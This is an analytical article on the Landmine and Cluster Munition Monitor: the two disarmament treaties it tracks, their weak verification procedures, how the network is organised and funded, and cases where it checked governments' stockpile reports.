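# The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor: civil-society reporting on treaty compliance

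## The two treaties and the network that reports on them

The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (the Monitor) is a research network of non-governmental organisations that reports every year on governments' compliance with two disarmament treaties. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and stay dangerous for years. The Monitor belongs to ICBL-CMC, formed by the merger of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and the Cluster Munition Coalition. Neither treaty has an inspectorate, and the Monitor's reports have become the working record of who complies, although neither treaty mentions the network.

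### What the treaties ban and require

The Mine Ban Treaty, whose official title begins *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997 and entered into force on 1 March 1999. A state that ratifies it becomes a State Party and may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or help anyone else to do so. The words "never under any circumstances" leave no exception for civil war or retaliation, and states cannot attach reservations, the formal opt-outs common in other treaties. The treaty now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), after five European members left.

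Article 2 defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A mine designed for vehicles therefore stays legal even if it has an anti-handling device, which sets it off when someone tampers with it. Campaigners had wanted the definition to depend on a mine's effect instead. Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, writing in the UN disarmament research institute's journal *Disarmament Forum* (1999), reported that they won a partial concession at the final negotiations in Oslo. Delegates stated for the diplomatic record that an antivehicle mine counts as an antipersonnel mine if an innocent, unintentional act can set it off. The treaty text does not include that understanding. Under the interpretation used in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the ban also covers improvised bombs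 triggered by a person's presence or touch.

Each State Party must destroy its stockpile within four years of the treaty taking effect for it, and clear the mined land under its jurisdiction or control within ten. Land suspected of containing mines counts as mined. The four-year limit cannot be extended. For clearance, a state can ask the other members for up to ten more years, and can ask again later; they decide by majority vote. Article 3 lets a State Party keep some mines for training and for developing detection and clearance techniques (its "retained mines"), but no more than the minimum "absolutely necessary". The treaty gives no number, but negotiators in Oslo agreed for the record that they meant hundreds or thousands, not tens of thousands. By 1999, Goose and Wareham listed Japan as planning to keep 15,000.

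The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) approved the second treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force in 2010. Its central ban repeats that of the Mine Ban Treaty almost word for word. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional weapon that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

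The later treaty sets somewhat different deadlines. States have eight years to destroy stockpiles, with extensions of up to four years at a time, and ten years to clear contaminated land, with extensions of up to five. If fighting leaves new remnants after a state has joined, the ten years run from the end of hostilities. The treaty also goes further on survivors by requiring every State Party to provide care and support to victims on its own territory, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty calls for such help only from states "in a position to do so". Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) put the later treaty's membership at 124 countries, a figure that probably includes states that have signed without ratifying.

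### The official compliance machinery

Both treaties require states to report on themselves. A State Party must send the UN Secretary-General a transparency report under Article 7 within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then an update on the previous calendar year by 30 April each year. For mines, the report must cover the stockpile by type and quantity, the location of known or suspected mined areas, retained mines and the institutions that hold them, progress in destruction, and the state of any former mine factories. It must also include technical details and colour photographs of each mine type, to help deminers recognise what they find. The cluster munitions treaty also requires states to report on help for survivors and national funding for the work. The Secretary-General passes the reports on to the other members, but nobody in this process is responsible for checking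 whether they are true.

Article 9 of each treaty requires members to pass any laws needed, including criminal penalties, to stop people on their territory from doing what the treaty forbids. These laws extend the ban to individuals and armed groups, who cannot join a treaty themselves. When the Monitor first counted, only 14 of the 82 governments that had ratified the Mine Ban Treaty had passed such a law. Some of the others said they didn't need one because they had never owned mines or had any on their territory.

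For suspected violations there is Article 8. In the Mine Ban Treaty the procedure runs as follows.

1. A State Party with doubts about another sends it a Request for Clarification through the Secretary-General. The other state has 28 days to answer.
2. If the answer is missing or unsatisfactory, the first state can take the matter to the next Meeting of States Parties, the members' regular conference, or propose a Special Meeting. A third of the members must back a Special Meeting within 14 days, and it must then convene within another 14.
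3. The meeting decides whether to pursue the matter. If it wants more facts it authorises a fact-finding mission, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a simple majority of those voting.
4. Up to nine experts travel, on at least 72 hours' notice, for at most 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. The host must open the relevant places to them and do its best to let them speak to the relevant people, though it may shield sensitive equipment and respect its own constitutional limits on searches.
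5. The experts report to the meeting, which can ask the state to put things right by a set date or suggest other procedures "in conformity with international law". Failing consensus, this takes two-thirds of the votes.

Trevor Findlay, then head of VERTIC, a London research centre on verification, assessed the procedure in the same issue as Goose and Wareham. He read the closing phrase about international law as a euphemism for sanctions or for referral to the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. Parts of the design impressed him. A simple majority can send a mission, while an inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty needs 30 of the 51 votes in that treaty's executive council. The suspected state seems to have no right to refuse the mission. The duty to help the experts reach witnesses had no precedent in arms control.

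If every time limit runs to its end, the experts arrive about two months after the first letter, not counting the time the meeting takes to decide. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, the executive council has twelve hours to rule on an inspection request, and the accuser need not ask for clarification first. The lawyer Hayashi (2006), in *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives*, concluded that a state could probably use the delay to hide a factory or a stockpile. She also found that if a mission does find a violation, no rule obliges the meeting to take any particular action, and none covers a state that keeps ignoring its suggestions. Findlay worried more about the politics. Without routine inspections of every state, any request for a mission would look like an accusation, and he thought states unlikely ever to make one.

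Only a State Party can start any of this. An organisation has no standing under Article 8, even if it has good evidence of new mine-laying, and it can attend the members' meetings only as an invited observer.

The cluster munitions treaty has even fewer procedures for addressing compliance concerns. Its Article 8 keeps the Request for Clarification and the referral to the next meeting, but omits the Special Meeting and the fact-finding mission. Members may adopt further procedures, and a separate article mentions the International Court of Justice for disputes. The drafters made these omissions in 2008, when they had more than nine years of the Mine Ban Treaty's operation to learn from.

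### Why the negotiators did without inspectors

Arms control treaties usually have strict verification because undetected cheating could endanger the states that comply. The mine ban, however, came out of a humanitarian campaign. In 1996 governments revised an older agreement on conventional weapons but declined to ban mines outright. They could then negotiate a ban either in the Conference on Disarmament, the established forum in Geneva, or outside it. Australia, Russia and the United States preferred the Conference. Russia maintained that nobody could devise a simple and cheap way of verifying such a complicated ban. The governments keenest on the Conference were also among the most sceptical about verification, so others suspected them of hoping that the treaty would fail there. The Conference's consensus rule blocked talks in any case. Canada and a group of mostly small and medium-sized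 states then negotiated outside it, with the ICBL and the International Committee of the Red Cross closely involved, in what became the Ottawa Process.

Supporters of a ban disagreed about verification. Germany wanted the usual arms control provisions, Canada wanted moderate ones, and Mexico wanted none, a position that appealed to many of the African delegations. Findlay reports that Austria, which wrote the drafts, left verification out of the first one in February 1997, partly to keep the text simple. Experts who met in Vienna that month thought this was too little. The next draft let any State Party demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and a board of eminent experts would rule on the demand within 24 hours. Some delegations found this too intrusive when 120 states met in Königswinter, Germany, in April.

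Austria's third draft kept much of the idea but softened the wording. It changed "verification of compliance" to "facilitation and clarification of compliance" and "on-site inspection" to "fact-finding mission", and it moved the decision from the experts to the assembled states. In Oslo that September, delegates expanded the article from seven paragraphs to twenty, mostly by adding safeguards for the host state and the visiting experts. They also cut the deadline for the first transparency report from a year to 180 days.

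Several considerations worked against strict verification. Mines are small, cheap and easy to make, so a serious inspection system looked expensive, and governments were already paying for two new ones, for chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Few thought a state could gain much by cheating, because mines are mainly defensive and a country invaded by an army that laid them would have worse problems than the mines. Steffen Kongstad, a Norwegian diplomat writing in the same UNIDIR issue, recalled that the mine-affected countries opposed any standing secretariat because they wanted the money spent on dealing with mines. The ICBL had itself proposed a verification annex in 1996, Hayashi notes, but many campaigners were ready to give up strict verification for an early treaty. The Red Cross favoured an independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use, but urged states not to let the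 issue hold up the ban.

Findlay went through the life of a mine stage by stage and found some parts of the ban easier to verify than others. Observers on site can easily confirm that a state has destroyed the stockpile it declared, but no one can prove that it declared everything. Satellites are of little help in finding mine factories, which don't need to be large and give off no telltale emissions. Smuggled mines are about as hard to catch as smuggled drugs. Use is easier to detect, since mines in the ground get noticed, though often only after they have killed someone. A total ban also makes violations simpler to establish, because a single newly laid mine is a violation and nobody has to count mines against a quota. Findlay called the treaty imperfect and wanted at least a modest secretariat and routine visits to declared stockpiles. But he thought it churlish to condemn a ban that might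 otherwise have taken years longer, while mines killed and maimed more people.

Some legal scholars defended the weak verification machinery on principle. They argued that humanitarian law works through fear of disapproval, so non-governmental organisations should be strengthened as watchdogs. Hayashi accepted the force of stigma but rejected the conclusion, since stigma and verification can reinforce each other. That seems right. Even for treaties with inspectors, UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) treats deterrence as dependent on states' wish to avoid disapproval and punishment, and disapproval requires someone to establish what states have done.

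### How the Monitor began and what it publishes

ICBL took on that job before the treaty was in force. In June 1998, after months of discussion, it formally agreed to create Landmine Monitor. That September, 150 campaigners met in Dublin to study how others monitored agreements on human rights, refugees, the environment and nuclear disarmament, as well as the new peace accord in Northern Ireland. No single model suited mines, but Goose and Wareham reported that the useful common elements were regular reporting, a database and an annual report. The new network was built around them.

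More than eighty researchers gathered material in over 100 countries. ICBL released their report on 3 May 1999 in Maputo, Mozambique, at the First Meeting of States Parties. It ran to 1,100 pages, with an entry on every country in the world and a forty-page summary in six languages. This gave the campaigners a worldwide baseline almost four months before governments' first official transparency reports were due on 27 August. According to the report, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had all used mines in 1998 after signing the treaty. Senegal then denied this. Findlay saw an advantage in unofficial monitoring because an official body would find it difficult to publicise an alleged violation. He also judged mines far better suited to this kind of monitoring than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

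A decade later, in November 2008, the network decided to cover the new convention on cluster munitions as well, weeks before it opened for signature. It published its first report on cluster munitions in May 2009. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's own history dates the present name to December 2009, but the 2025 edition gives 2010, the year the annual *Cluster Munition Monitor* began. The two parent campaigns merged in January 2011.

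In that 2025 edition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines describes the Monitor as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime", wording that dates from 1999. It also calls the Monitor the de facto monitoring regime for both treaties. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first slightly understates the Monitor's role. UNIDIR and VERTIC use "monitoring" to mean collecting information, and "verification" to mean the wider process of collecting and analysing it to judge whether a party complies. The Monitor does judge compliance, but it has no right of entry and no power to make a government answer. Its researchers work from publicly available information and sometimes go on field missions, but the Monitor does not send them into danger or report from war zones.

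The Monitor's main products are two annual reports, *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*, and online country profiles. Each annual report deals mainly with the previous calendar year and appears before the relevant Meeting of States Parties, so that delegates have it when they review the treaty. Shorter factsheets and briefing papers accompany other treaty meetings. *Preliminary Casualty Data June 2026* (2026), for example, gave early 2025 figures months before the full report. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* came out on 8 September 2026 and *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the 28th in its series, on 24 November.

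## Building and paying for a monitoring network

The campaigners who met in Dublin in September 1998 had about eight months to produce something useful for the First Meeting of States Parties. The ICBL had never acted as a watchdog, and it had no inspectors and no right to enter military bases, but it had more than 1,400 member organisations in over ninety countries. As Goose and Wareham described in UNIDIR's *Framework for a Mine-Free World* (1999), it drew on these members to form a reporting network that would supply the database and the annual report.

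### Why a network, a database and an annual report

By using its own members as researchers, the ICBL reached a hundred countries within months. It also recruited journalists, academics and research institutes. Local researchers speak the language and understand their country's mine problem. Most also stay for several reports, as Wareham explained in a chapter of Borrie and Martin Randin's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006), so they have time to build lasting contacts.

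The research also gave members something to do after governments had signed the treaty, when many people expected the campaign to declare victory and wind down. The Carnegie Endowment (2000), an American think tank, noted that the ICBL intended the report partly to keep its members energised. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign, described the monitoring process as a powerful tool for campaigners as well as a source of findings.

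The database is the least visible of the three parts. Researchers used basic software to track mine casualties, and the records were also useful for analysing evidence of new mine-laying. A central database also lets editors compare a government's latest claim with its earlier ones.

The Monitor times its annual report for the Meeting of States Parties, so its staff cannot move the deadline. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *About Landmine Monitor* (1999), the first research grants went out in late October 1998 and the final country reports were ready by 1 March. A small team at Human Rights Watch then had the rest of March to edit and assemble 1,100 pages, which left April for printing. The campaign regretted that the schedule left no time for a full synthesis of its researchers' findings.

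### From core group to committee

Five organisations ran the early Monitor as its Core Group and took all the main decisions. Human Rights Watch did research and advocacy. Handicap International and Norwegian People's Aid worked in the field on mine clearance and help for survivors. The Kenya Coalition Against Landmines and Mines Action Canada were national campaigns. Human Rights Watch was a natural choice for lead agency because it alone had previously tracked the states that made mines. It held the role until 2004, when Mines Action Canada took over.

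The Monitor now has a more formal structure. The 2025 edition describes a Monitoring and Research Committee, part of ICBL-CMC's Governance Board, that oversees the Monitor's plans and reviews what it publishes. A project manager, Éléa Boureux in 2025, coordinates the research, editing and production. Under her, an editorial team of twelve does much of the research and writing. Five people cover ban policy (treaty membership and the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of mines). Six cover the weapons' impact, including contamination, casualties and help for victims, and one tracks funding for mine action (clearance and related work).

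Three of the five founding organisations still have seats on the committee: Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and Handicap International, now called Humanity & Inclusion. The other two, from Kenya and Norway, had left by the time ICBL-CMC published *Landmine Monitor 2019* (2019), when every organisation on the committee came from Europe or North America. By 2025 the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines, from a country with a serious mine problem, had joined.

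### A production year

The 2025 cycle shows how the work now runs. In January, the editorial team began gathering information, updating the online country profiles and drafting chapters on each theme, mainly about events in 2024. Governments' transparency reports were due at the end of April, and they give researchers a baseline for much of the later work.

The team has to work on more than one report at once. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) went through the same committee and came out on 15 September, while research for the landmine report continued into October. Anna Lim, an editorial consultant, did the final editing of the landmine report in October and November with help from Boureux and two interns, and the report then went to a printer in Switzerland.

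ICBL-CMC (2025) released the report on 1 December, the opening day of the treaty meeting. Four of its researchers presented the findings in Geneva at an event that UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) describes as the global launch. The UN's disarmament research institute hosted the event, as it regularly does. The same day, UN News (2025) reported the main casualty figure, 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024, and the report's warning about states leaving the treaty.

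This timetable suits diplomats better than people who need information quickly. A mine laid in January 2024 might not appear in the annual report for 23 months. Factsheets and preliminary figures shorten the wait for some subjects, but researchers then have to publish before they have all their sources.

### Why the network shrank

The number of country researchers rose quickly and then fell a long way. It grew from just over 80 in 1999 to 115 organisations and individuals in 95 countries in 2000, by the Carnegie Endowment's count. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, gave a figure of 122 researchers from 95 countries for the third report, in 2001. The 2004 edition had 110 researchers from 93 countries. Wareham called this the largest network so far, but the Acronym Institute's figure for 2001 was higher.

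Sometime after 2010, Mines Action Canada put the number of researchers at over 70. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *The people*, an incomplete list for 2022, names twenty researchers covering thirty countries. One of them, Ayman Sorour, was the sole researcher for twelve countries, from Mauritania to the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted only "more than a dozen" researchers for more than thirty countries.

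These figures aren't fully comparable, because the count for 2000 mixes organisations with individuals, and the 2025 count leaves out the twelve-member editorial team and the campaigners who help it. But under any definition, a dozen or so people is a much smaller network than that of 2001, and research has moved from the countries concerned to a central team.

The 2025 edition gives no reason beyond a general remark about limited time, resources and sources, so any explanation is an inference. Part of the explanation is that the publication format changed. Until 2009 the Monitor published one very long annual report, with a summary. Since 2010 it has published two shorter global reports, such as the 163-page landmine report of 2025, and kept country information online. Many countries have no mines in the ground and have already destroyed their stockpiles, so a researcher there would find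 little new each year. Governments also publish far more than they did in 1999. A separate series called *Clearing the Mines*, which is listed among the projects in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, now covers clearance country by country.

The new format cannot explain the whole decline, because Mines Action Canada still counted over 70 researchers after it was introduced. Money and fatigue probably explain much of the rest. In 2006 Wareham wrote that combining advocacy with research had exhausted many of the people involved, most of whom earned little or nothing for it. She thought both the campaigning and the research had suffered, with researchers probing less deeply than before. The network was then near its peak, with more than a hundred people sharing the work. The present team is much smaller and has to finish two annual reports within three months of each other.

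Central research has advantages. A small permanent team can apply the same definitions and standards of evidence throughout. In 2004, by contrast, only 22 of the 110 researchers spoke English as a first language, and the editors had less than three months to turn their drafts into consistent entries on every country. Central research also puts fewer local people at odds with their own governments.

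The Monitor acknowledges that its local researchers find information that in many cases nobody could gather remotely. They can also visit a ministry and keep asking, which is likely to be more effective than an email from Geneva. Wareham recalled that such pressure sometimes helped civil servants get stockpile figures from their own reluctant defence ministries.

The latest casualty figures suggest what can happen when the Monitor lacks good local sources. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) takes its Myanmar figure from UNICEF alone because the Monitor's own compilation was not ready. For Nigeria, it counts 296 casualties using ACLED, a database of conflict events, while the Nigerian government reported 577. UN data suggest that the government's total includes people hurt in air and artillery strikes, which the Monitor excludes.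 Such strikes made up about a third of the incidents. Taking a third off 577 would still leave about 385, so the Monitor's preliminary count is probably too low, as its researchers accept. A researcher in northeast Nigeria would have had a better chance of explaining the difference, though perhaps not of resolving it.

Although the network was large, its coverage was thin in countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty, where monitoring mattered most. In 2006, Wareham reported campaign contacts or researchers in only 22 of these 40 countries. Civil society and journalists found it very difficult to work in more than three-quarters of the 40, so some of the governments most likely to lay mines were always hard to monitor up close.

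### Who pays

According to Wareham, seven governments and the Open Society Institute, a private foundation, gave or pledged US$1,138,713 for the first report. The governments were Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. By 2004 the total had risen by 72 per cent, to US$1,955,629. Wareham writes that sixteen governments contributed that year and names sixteen in a note, although the note gives their number as eleven. The European Commission and UNICEF also gave money.

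This was a cheap way to monitor the whole world. The 2004 funding works out to less than $18,000 for each of the 110 researchers, and it also had to pay for editing, printing and meetings. The low cost depended on people working for very little, which partly explains the exhaustion.

The list of donors has since shrunk. As of 1 November 2025, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines thanked Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the United States and the Holy See, along with private donors it did not name. Eight of the sixteen governments from 2004 are no longer listed: Belgium, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The 2025 list doesn't include amounts, so the remaining donors may have made up the difference, but the Monitor now has fewer governments to rely on if one stops paying.

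In February 2025 the United States froze its foreign assistance. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the freeze disrupted mine clearance in several regions, that cancelled grants later reduced capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan, and that other major donors had also begun to cut back. The Monitor still listed the United States as a donor nine months after the freeze, but it depends on some of the same aid budgets as clearance work.

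US funding is restricted to research on contamination, casualties, clearance, risk education, victim assistance and mine action funding. It does not cover ban policy research, in which the Monitor reports who has used, made or transferred mines. The United States has not joined the treaty, and in 2024 it decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

The limit protects the Monitor from the accusation that Washington pays for the chapter on US policy, but the separation is incomplete because a grant for counting casualties frees other money for ban policy. The limit also leaves compliance research more exposed than the Monitor's other work. If the donors without such conditions left, the Monitor could keep counting casualties for some time after it could no longer investigate violations.

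### Researchers who campaign

Most researchers in the early network wore what Wareham called two "hats", representing the ICBL in their country and reporting on that country for the Monitor. Some also commented on their government's draft transparency report, which the Monitor would later analyse. Wareham defended this arrangement by saying that the ICBL and the Monitor made decisions separately. The Monitor mainly supplied facts, and the ICBL publicly drew conclusions from them. She conceded that outsiders could find the distinction confusing.

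The committee that reviews the Monitor can catch mistakes, but it is not an outside check. Five of the twelve members named in the 2025 edition also worked on the report. They included Mark Hiznay, who worked on the ban policy research and represented Human Rights Watch on the committee, and Wareham, who led the ban policy team. On the day that edition was launched, Human Rights Watch (2025) called on governments to condemn the withdrawals from the treaty, and it issued another statement, *Landmines* (2026), on the day the next edition appeared. The other seven committee members all came from ICBL-CMC or its member organisations. One of them, Camilo Serna of the Colombian campaign, had been the Monitor's researcher for Colombia in 2022.

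The Monitor's research method provides better safeguards. Researchers rely largely on public information, which others can look up. The Monitor lets governments reply to serious allegations before publication and posts late replies in full on its website. It also asks for corrections, which accused governments have a strong incentive to provide.

Although a campaign ran it, the Monitor was careful about accusing individual States Parties of breaking the treaty. Between 1999 and 2005 it reported no definitive evidence that any of them had used mines. In its strongest case, it found what Wareham called serious evidence that Uganda had used mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it did not make a definite finding.

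Campaigning seems more likely to colour the Monitor's account of trends than its accusations against governments, which have a motive to challenge false ones. Hardly anyone has a motive to challenge a flattering account of the treaty's success. In 1999 Goose and Wareham wrote that the fall in mine use was arguably due mainly to the movement to ban mines, to which they belonged. They were more careful about casualties, and allowed that the drop in Cambodia might simply reflect less fighting. By 2006 Wareham was crediting the wider international community and the end of some wars.

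Some member organisations also have a financial interest. In 1999 Handicap International, Norwegian People's Aid and Mines Advisory Group together employed about 4,000 local experts in mine action. The first two sat on the Core Group of the Monitor, which reported how much governments spent on such work and where more was needed. DanChurchAid, which clears mines, is now on the committee. This is a reason to read calls for more money with some care, though it doesn't make the funding figures wrong.

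### Donors who are also monitored

Governments were involved with the Monitor from the beginning. According to the Monitor's own history, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) consulted key governments before creating it, and several states later hosted its annual research meetings. Austria, which had written the drafts of the treaty, helped pay for the first report and congratulated the ICBL in an appendix. The ICBL printed a notice that it took no responsibility for the accuracy of the appendices. The 2025 edition has a disclaimer that donors are not responsible for the content and do not necessarily endorse it, though this does less to protect the report from donor influence than to protect the donors.

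The Monitor and the campaign have repeatedly criticised the governments that fund them. In 1999 Goose and Wareham objected to legal provisions and statements from Canada and the United Kingdom, two of the first donors, that were meant to protect their soldiers in joint operations with an ally still using mines. They also warned that states letting the United States keep mines on their territory, including the United Kingdom and Norway, another donor, were probably breaking the treaty. A few years later the ICBL was pressing five countries that together held almost a third of all retained mines. Two of them, Turkey and Sweden, had helped fund the 2004 report. The cover of the 2025 edition shows mine survivors who had joined a protest against the American decision to send mines to Ukraine.

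So donor funding has not stopped the Monitor from reporting on these subjects. These cases cannot show whether editors have ever softened a sentence or avoided a line of inquiry, because a finding that nobody pursued leaves no trace. Having many donors helps because no single donor can do much damage by leaving. The shorter donor list in 2025 weakens that protection somewhat, and without the amounts, an outsider cannot tell whether one government now pays for a large part of the work.

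No independent evaluation of these questions seems to have been published in the Monitor's 28 years, though the governments that have paid for its reports since 1999 could have commissioned one. The fullest assessment of its early work is the chapter by Wareham, who helped to set it up and was still leading its ban policy research in 2025. An evaluator could trace each claim in a sample of country entries back to its source and compare the treatment of donors with that of other states.

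## Checking what states report about themselves

Most of what outsiders know about stocks of antipersonnel mines comes from the governments that hold them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines takes its figures for stockpiles, retained mines and destruction mainly from the transparency reports that States Parties send to the UN. The Monitor's researchers check these reports because the UN does not. They follow up on missing reports, compare each new one with earlier years and other evidence, and ask the government about anything that doesn't fit. They publish their findings, including any unanswered questions.

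### Getting the reports in

In the first years, many governments failed to file their initial report on time. The Monitor listed 36 states as late in 2000 and 37 in 2001. The campaign issued factsheets naming the late states and those with upcoming deadlines, and researchers approached every ministry involved in preparing the report. The number of late states fell to 30 in 2002, 15 in 2003, 12 in 2004 and six in 2005. According to Wareham's chapter in Borrie and Martin Randin, 63 per cent of states had filed an initial report in 2001 and 96 per cent by October 2005. The Monitor's reminders were probably only one cause of the improvement. From 2000 Belgium led a group of governments working on the same problem, and VERTIC wrote a guide to the reporting forms with the campaign's help.

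The campaign also pressed countries that had probably never owned a mine to submit reports. An official report of zero mines proves little by itself, but it commits the government to a claim that later evidence can contradict.

By late 2025, 163 of the 164 states whose initial reports were due had submitted them. The exception was Tuvalu, whose report had been due since 28 August 2012. In its *Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Mines Retained to the Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Human Rights Watch was still asking Tuvalu to submit the report and confirm that it has no mines. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined too recently for their reports to be due.

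That figure makes reporting look better than it is, because a state files an initial report only once and is counted as having reported from then on. The annual rate, which can fall, shows whether governments keep reporting. The 2025 edition of *Landmine Monitor* gives no annual rate for the latest reports, those covering 2024, because the UN's online database had technical faults in September 2025. Its figures on retained mines allow a rough estimate for some member states. Of the 62 states that keep mines for training, 15 with small holdings had no report for 2024 available by August 2025, four months after the deadline. Another six, with larger holdings, had given no current figure either; Kenya's latest dates from 2007 and Djibouti's from 2004. At most 41 of the 62, or about two-thirds, had therefore given up-to-date information that the Monitor could see. The rate may be different among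 states with no mines.

The gap also affects governments' own reviews of the treaty. The annual reports are the main source of data for measuring progress under the members' current five-year plan, according to an official paper for their December 2025 meeting, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025).

### Figures that don't add up

The simplest check is to subtract the mines a state reports using from its previous declared total and compare the result with its next declaration. Sri Lanka declared 7,339 retained mines for 2023 and reported using 2,304 in 2024, which should have left 5,035, but it declared 6,121. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines suggested that Sri Lanka may have acquired more mines without reporting them, but did not resolve the discrepancy. Tunisia's figures leave 21 mines unaccounted for, perhaps because the army used them in training between two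 reports. The Monitor also makes mistakes. Its 2025 text lists Oman among the states that have never reported using a retained mine, but its table shows Oman using 30 in 2024.

In May 2000, at a meeting of the treaty's committee on stockpile destruction, the campaign challenged Ecuador's plan to keep 170,344 mines for training, far more than the negotiators in Oslo had in mind. Other States Parties then also asked for an explanation, and an Ecuadorian delegate told the campaign that the number was a mistake. Ecuador's second report, that August, listed 170,344 mines as its entire stockpile. The country had transferred 154,344 of them for destruction between March and July, leaving 16,000 for training. In September 2001 it announced a further cut to 4,000, and by April 2003 the figure was 3,970. The 2025 edition lists 30.

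Wareham calls this a clear example of the Monitor influencing a state's behaviour, but her dates only partly support that. Ecuador had begun transferring mines in March, two months before the campaign's challenge. The wrong figure also equalled the full stockpile, as it would if an official had entered the total in the wrong place. So for the 154,344 mines, the campaign probably corrected the record and changed little else. The later reduction from 16,000 to 3,970 is better evidence of pressure, because a clerical error would not explain it.

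Turkmenistan's declared figure was wrong, and nobody could have discovered the error from the paperwork. On 28 February 2003, just before its deadline, the government reported that it had finished destroying its stockpile but was keeping 69,200 mines to train deminers. The campaign and several governments called this far too many. A year later Turkmenistan agreed to destroy them all and invited campaigners to watch. According to Human Rights Watch, which also sent people, the visitors discovered that the real number was 572,200. Most of the mines were of a type that aircraft scatter from containers, and Turkmenistan had counted the containers instead of the mines inside them.

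The Monitor had picked out the declaration because the number was high. The undercount, by a factor of more than eight, was discovered only because people were present during the destruction. If Turkmenistan had declared a few hundred containers as a few hundred mines, the figure would have looked normal and probably nobody would have visited.

The same doubt applies to China's much larger stockpile. China is not party to the treaty and does not have to report, but in 2014 it told the Monitor that it had fewer than five million mines. The Monitor had previously estimated 110 million. It still does not know whether China counted scatterable mines individually or by the container.

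### Evidence from outside the reports

Sometimes another source contradicts a state's account. In February 2001 the Nigerian army said that it had used most of its antipersonnel mines in the civil war of the 1960s and destroyed the rest soon afterwards. On 27 January 2002 an ammunition depot in Lagos caught fire and exploded, killing many people. That May, States Parties saw a presentation about the disaster, and the Monitor's researchers recognised antipersonnel mines in photographs of items recovered from the wreckage. The press had also reported that an antipersonnel mine injured someone the day after the fire. The Monitor asked Nigeria to explain. In its initial transparency report, in 2004, Nigeria declared 3,364 Dimbat mines.

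Nigeria declared the mines about three years after the army had denied having them and roughly two years after the photographs. It also said that it would keep all 3,364 for training and development, which the treaty allows. It no longer appears among the states with retained mines.

In its April 2025 report, Ukraine declared that it does not produce antipersonnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines compared this with social media posts by Ukrainian groups. One group was raising money to 3D-print 10,000 mines for drones to drop. Posts about another organisation, which claims to take requests directly from the military, suggest that it has mass-produced mines since at least January 2025. The Monitor published the denial alongside the posts but did not add Ukraine to its list of producing countries. That caution seems reasonable, since people appealing for donations have a motive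 to exaggerate what they make.

The fullest account of the early cases comes from Wareham, who was describing the successes of her own project. The source for the Turkmen undercount is Human Rights Watch, another insider. The reports that Ecuador and Nigeria filed with the UN could confirm or correct the numbers, but they would be less help in checking Wareham's claim about why the two governments changed them. The best evidence for that would be the governments' internal papers or the officials who wrote the reports.

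### Mines kept for training

Retained mines need a different kind of check because the treaty sets no maximum. The Monitor publishes each state's figure, which amounts to a ranking, and Human Rights Watch observed that no government likes to be at the top. Seventy-four states held more than 248,000 retained mines in 2005, while the 2025 edition lists 62 states with a total of about 110,000. The campaign focused on the five largest holders of 2005, and most of them have since cut their holdings deeply.

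| State | Retained mines, 2005 | Retained mines, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 16,125 | None listed |
| Turkey | 16,000 | 5,719 |
| Algeria | 15,030 | None listed |
| Bangladesh | 14,999 | 12,050 |
| Sweden | 14,798 | 5,041 |

The Monitor also checks whether the number of retained mines changes. Deminers who train with live mines use them up, so a figure that stays the same every year suggests that nobody is training with them. Bangladesh last reported using any in 2013, and Burundi, Cabo Verde and Togo have never reported using any. The campaign argues that mines kept for years without being used could amount to a stockpile, which the treaty forbids. It persuaded governments to include a request for details of planned and actual use in the action plan they adopted in Nairobi in 2004. Since the November 2024 review conference, the treaty's president has also been expected to contact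 any state that gives no information about its retained mines for two years in a row.

Some declared figures are too high. At least 13 states keep devices without fuzes or explosives, which no longer meet the treaty's definition of a mine, but several still report these devices as retained mines.

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2019 that no State Party had used its retained mines in combat, though there had been "some close calls" that quiet follow-up resolved. It did not name the countries. Such discretion may well get faster results than a public accusation, but it means outsiders cannot judge how close those states came to a violation.

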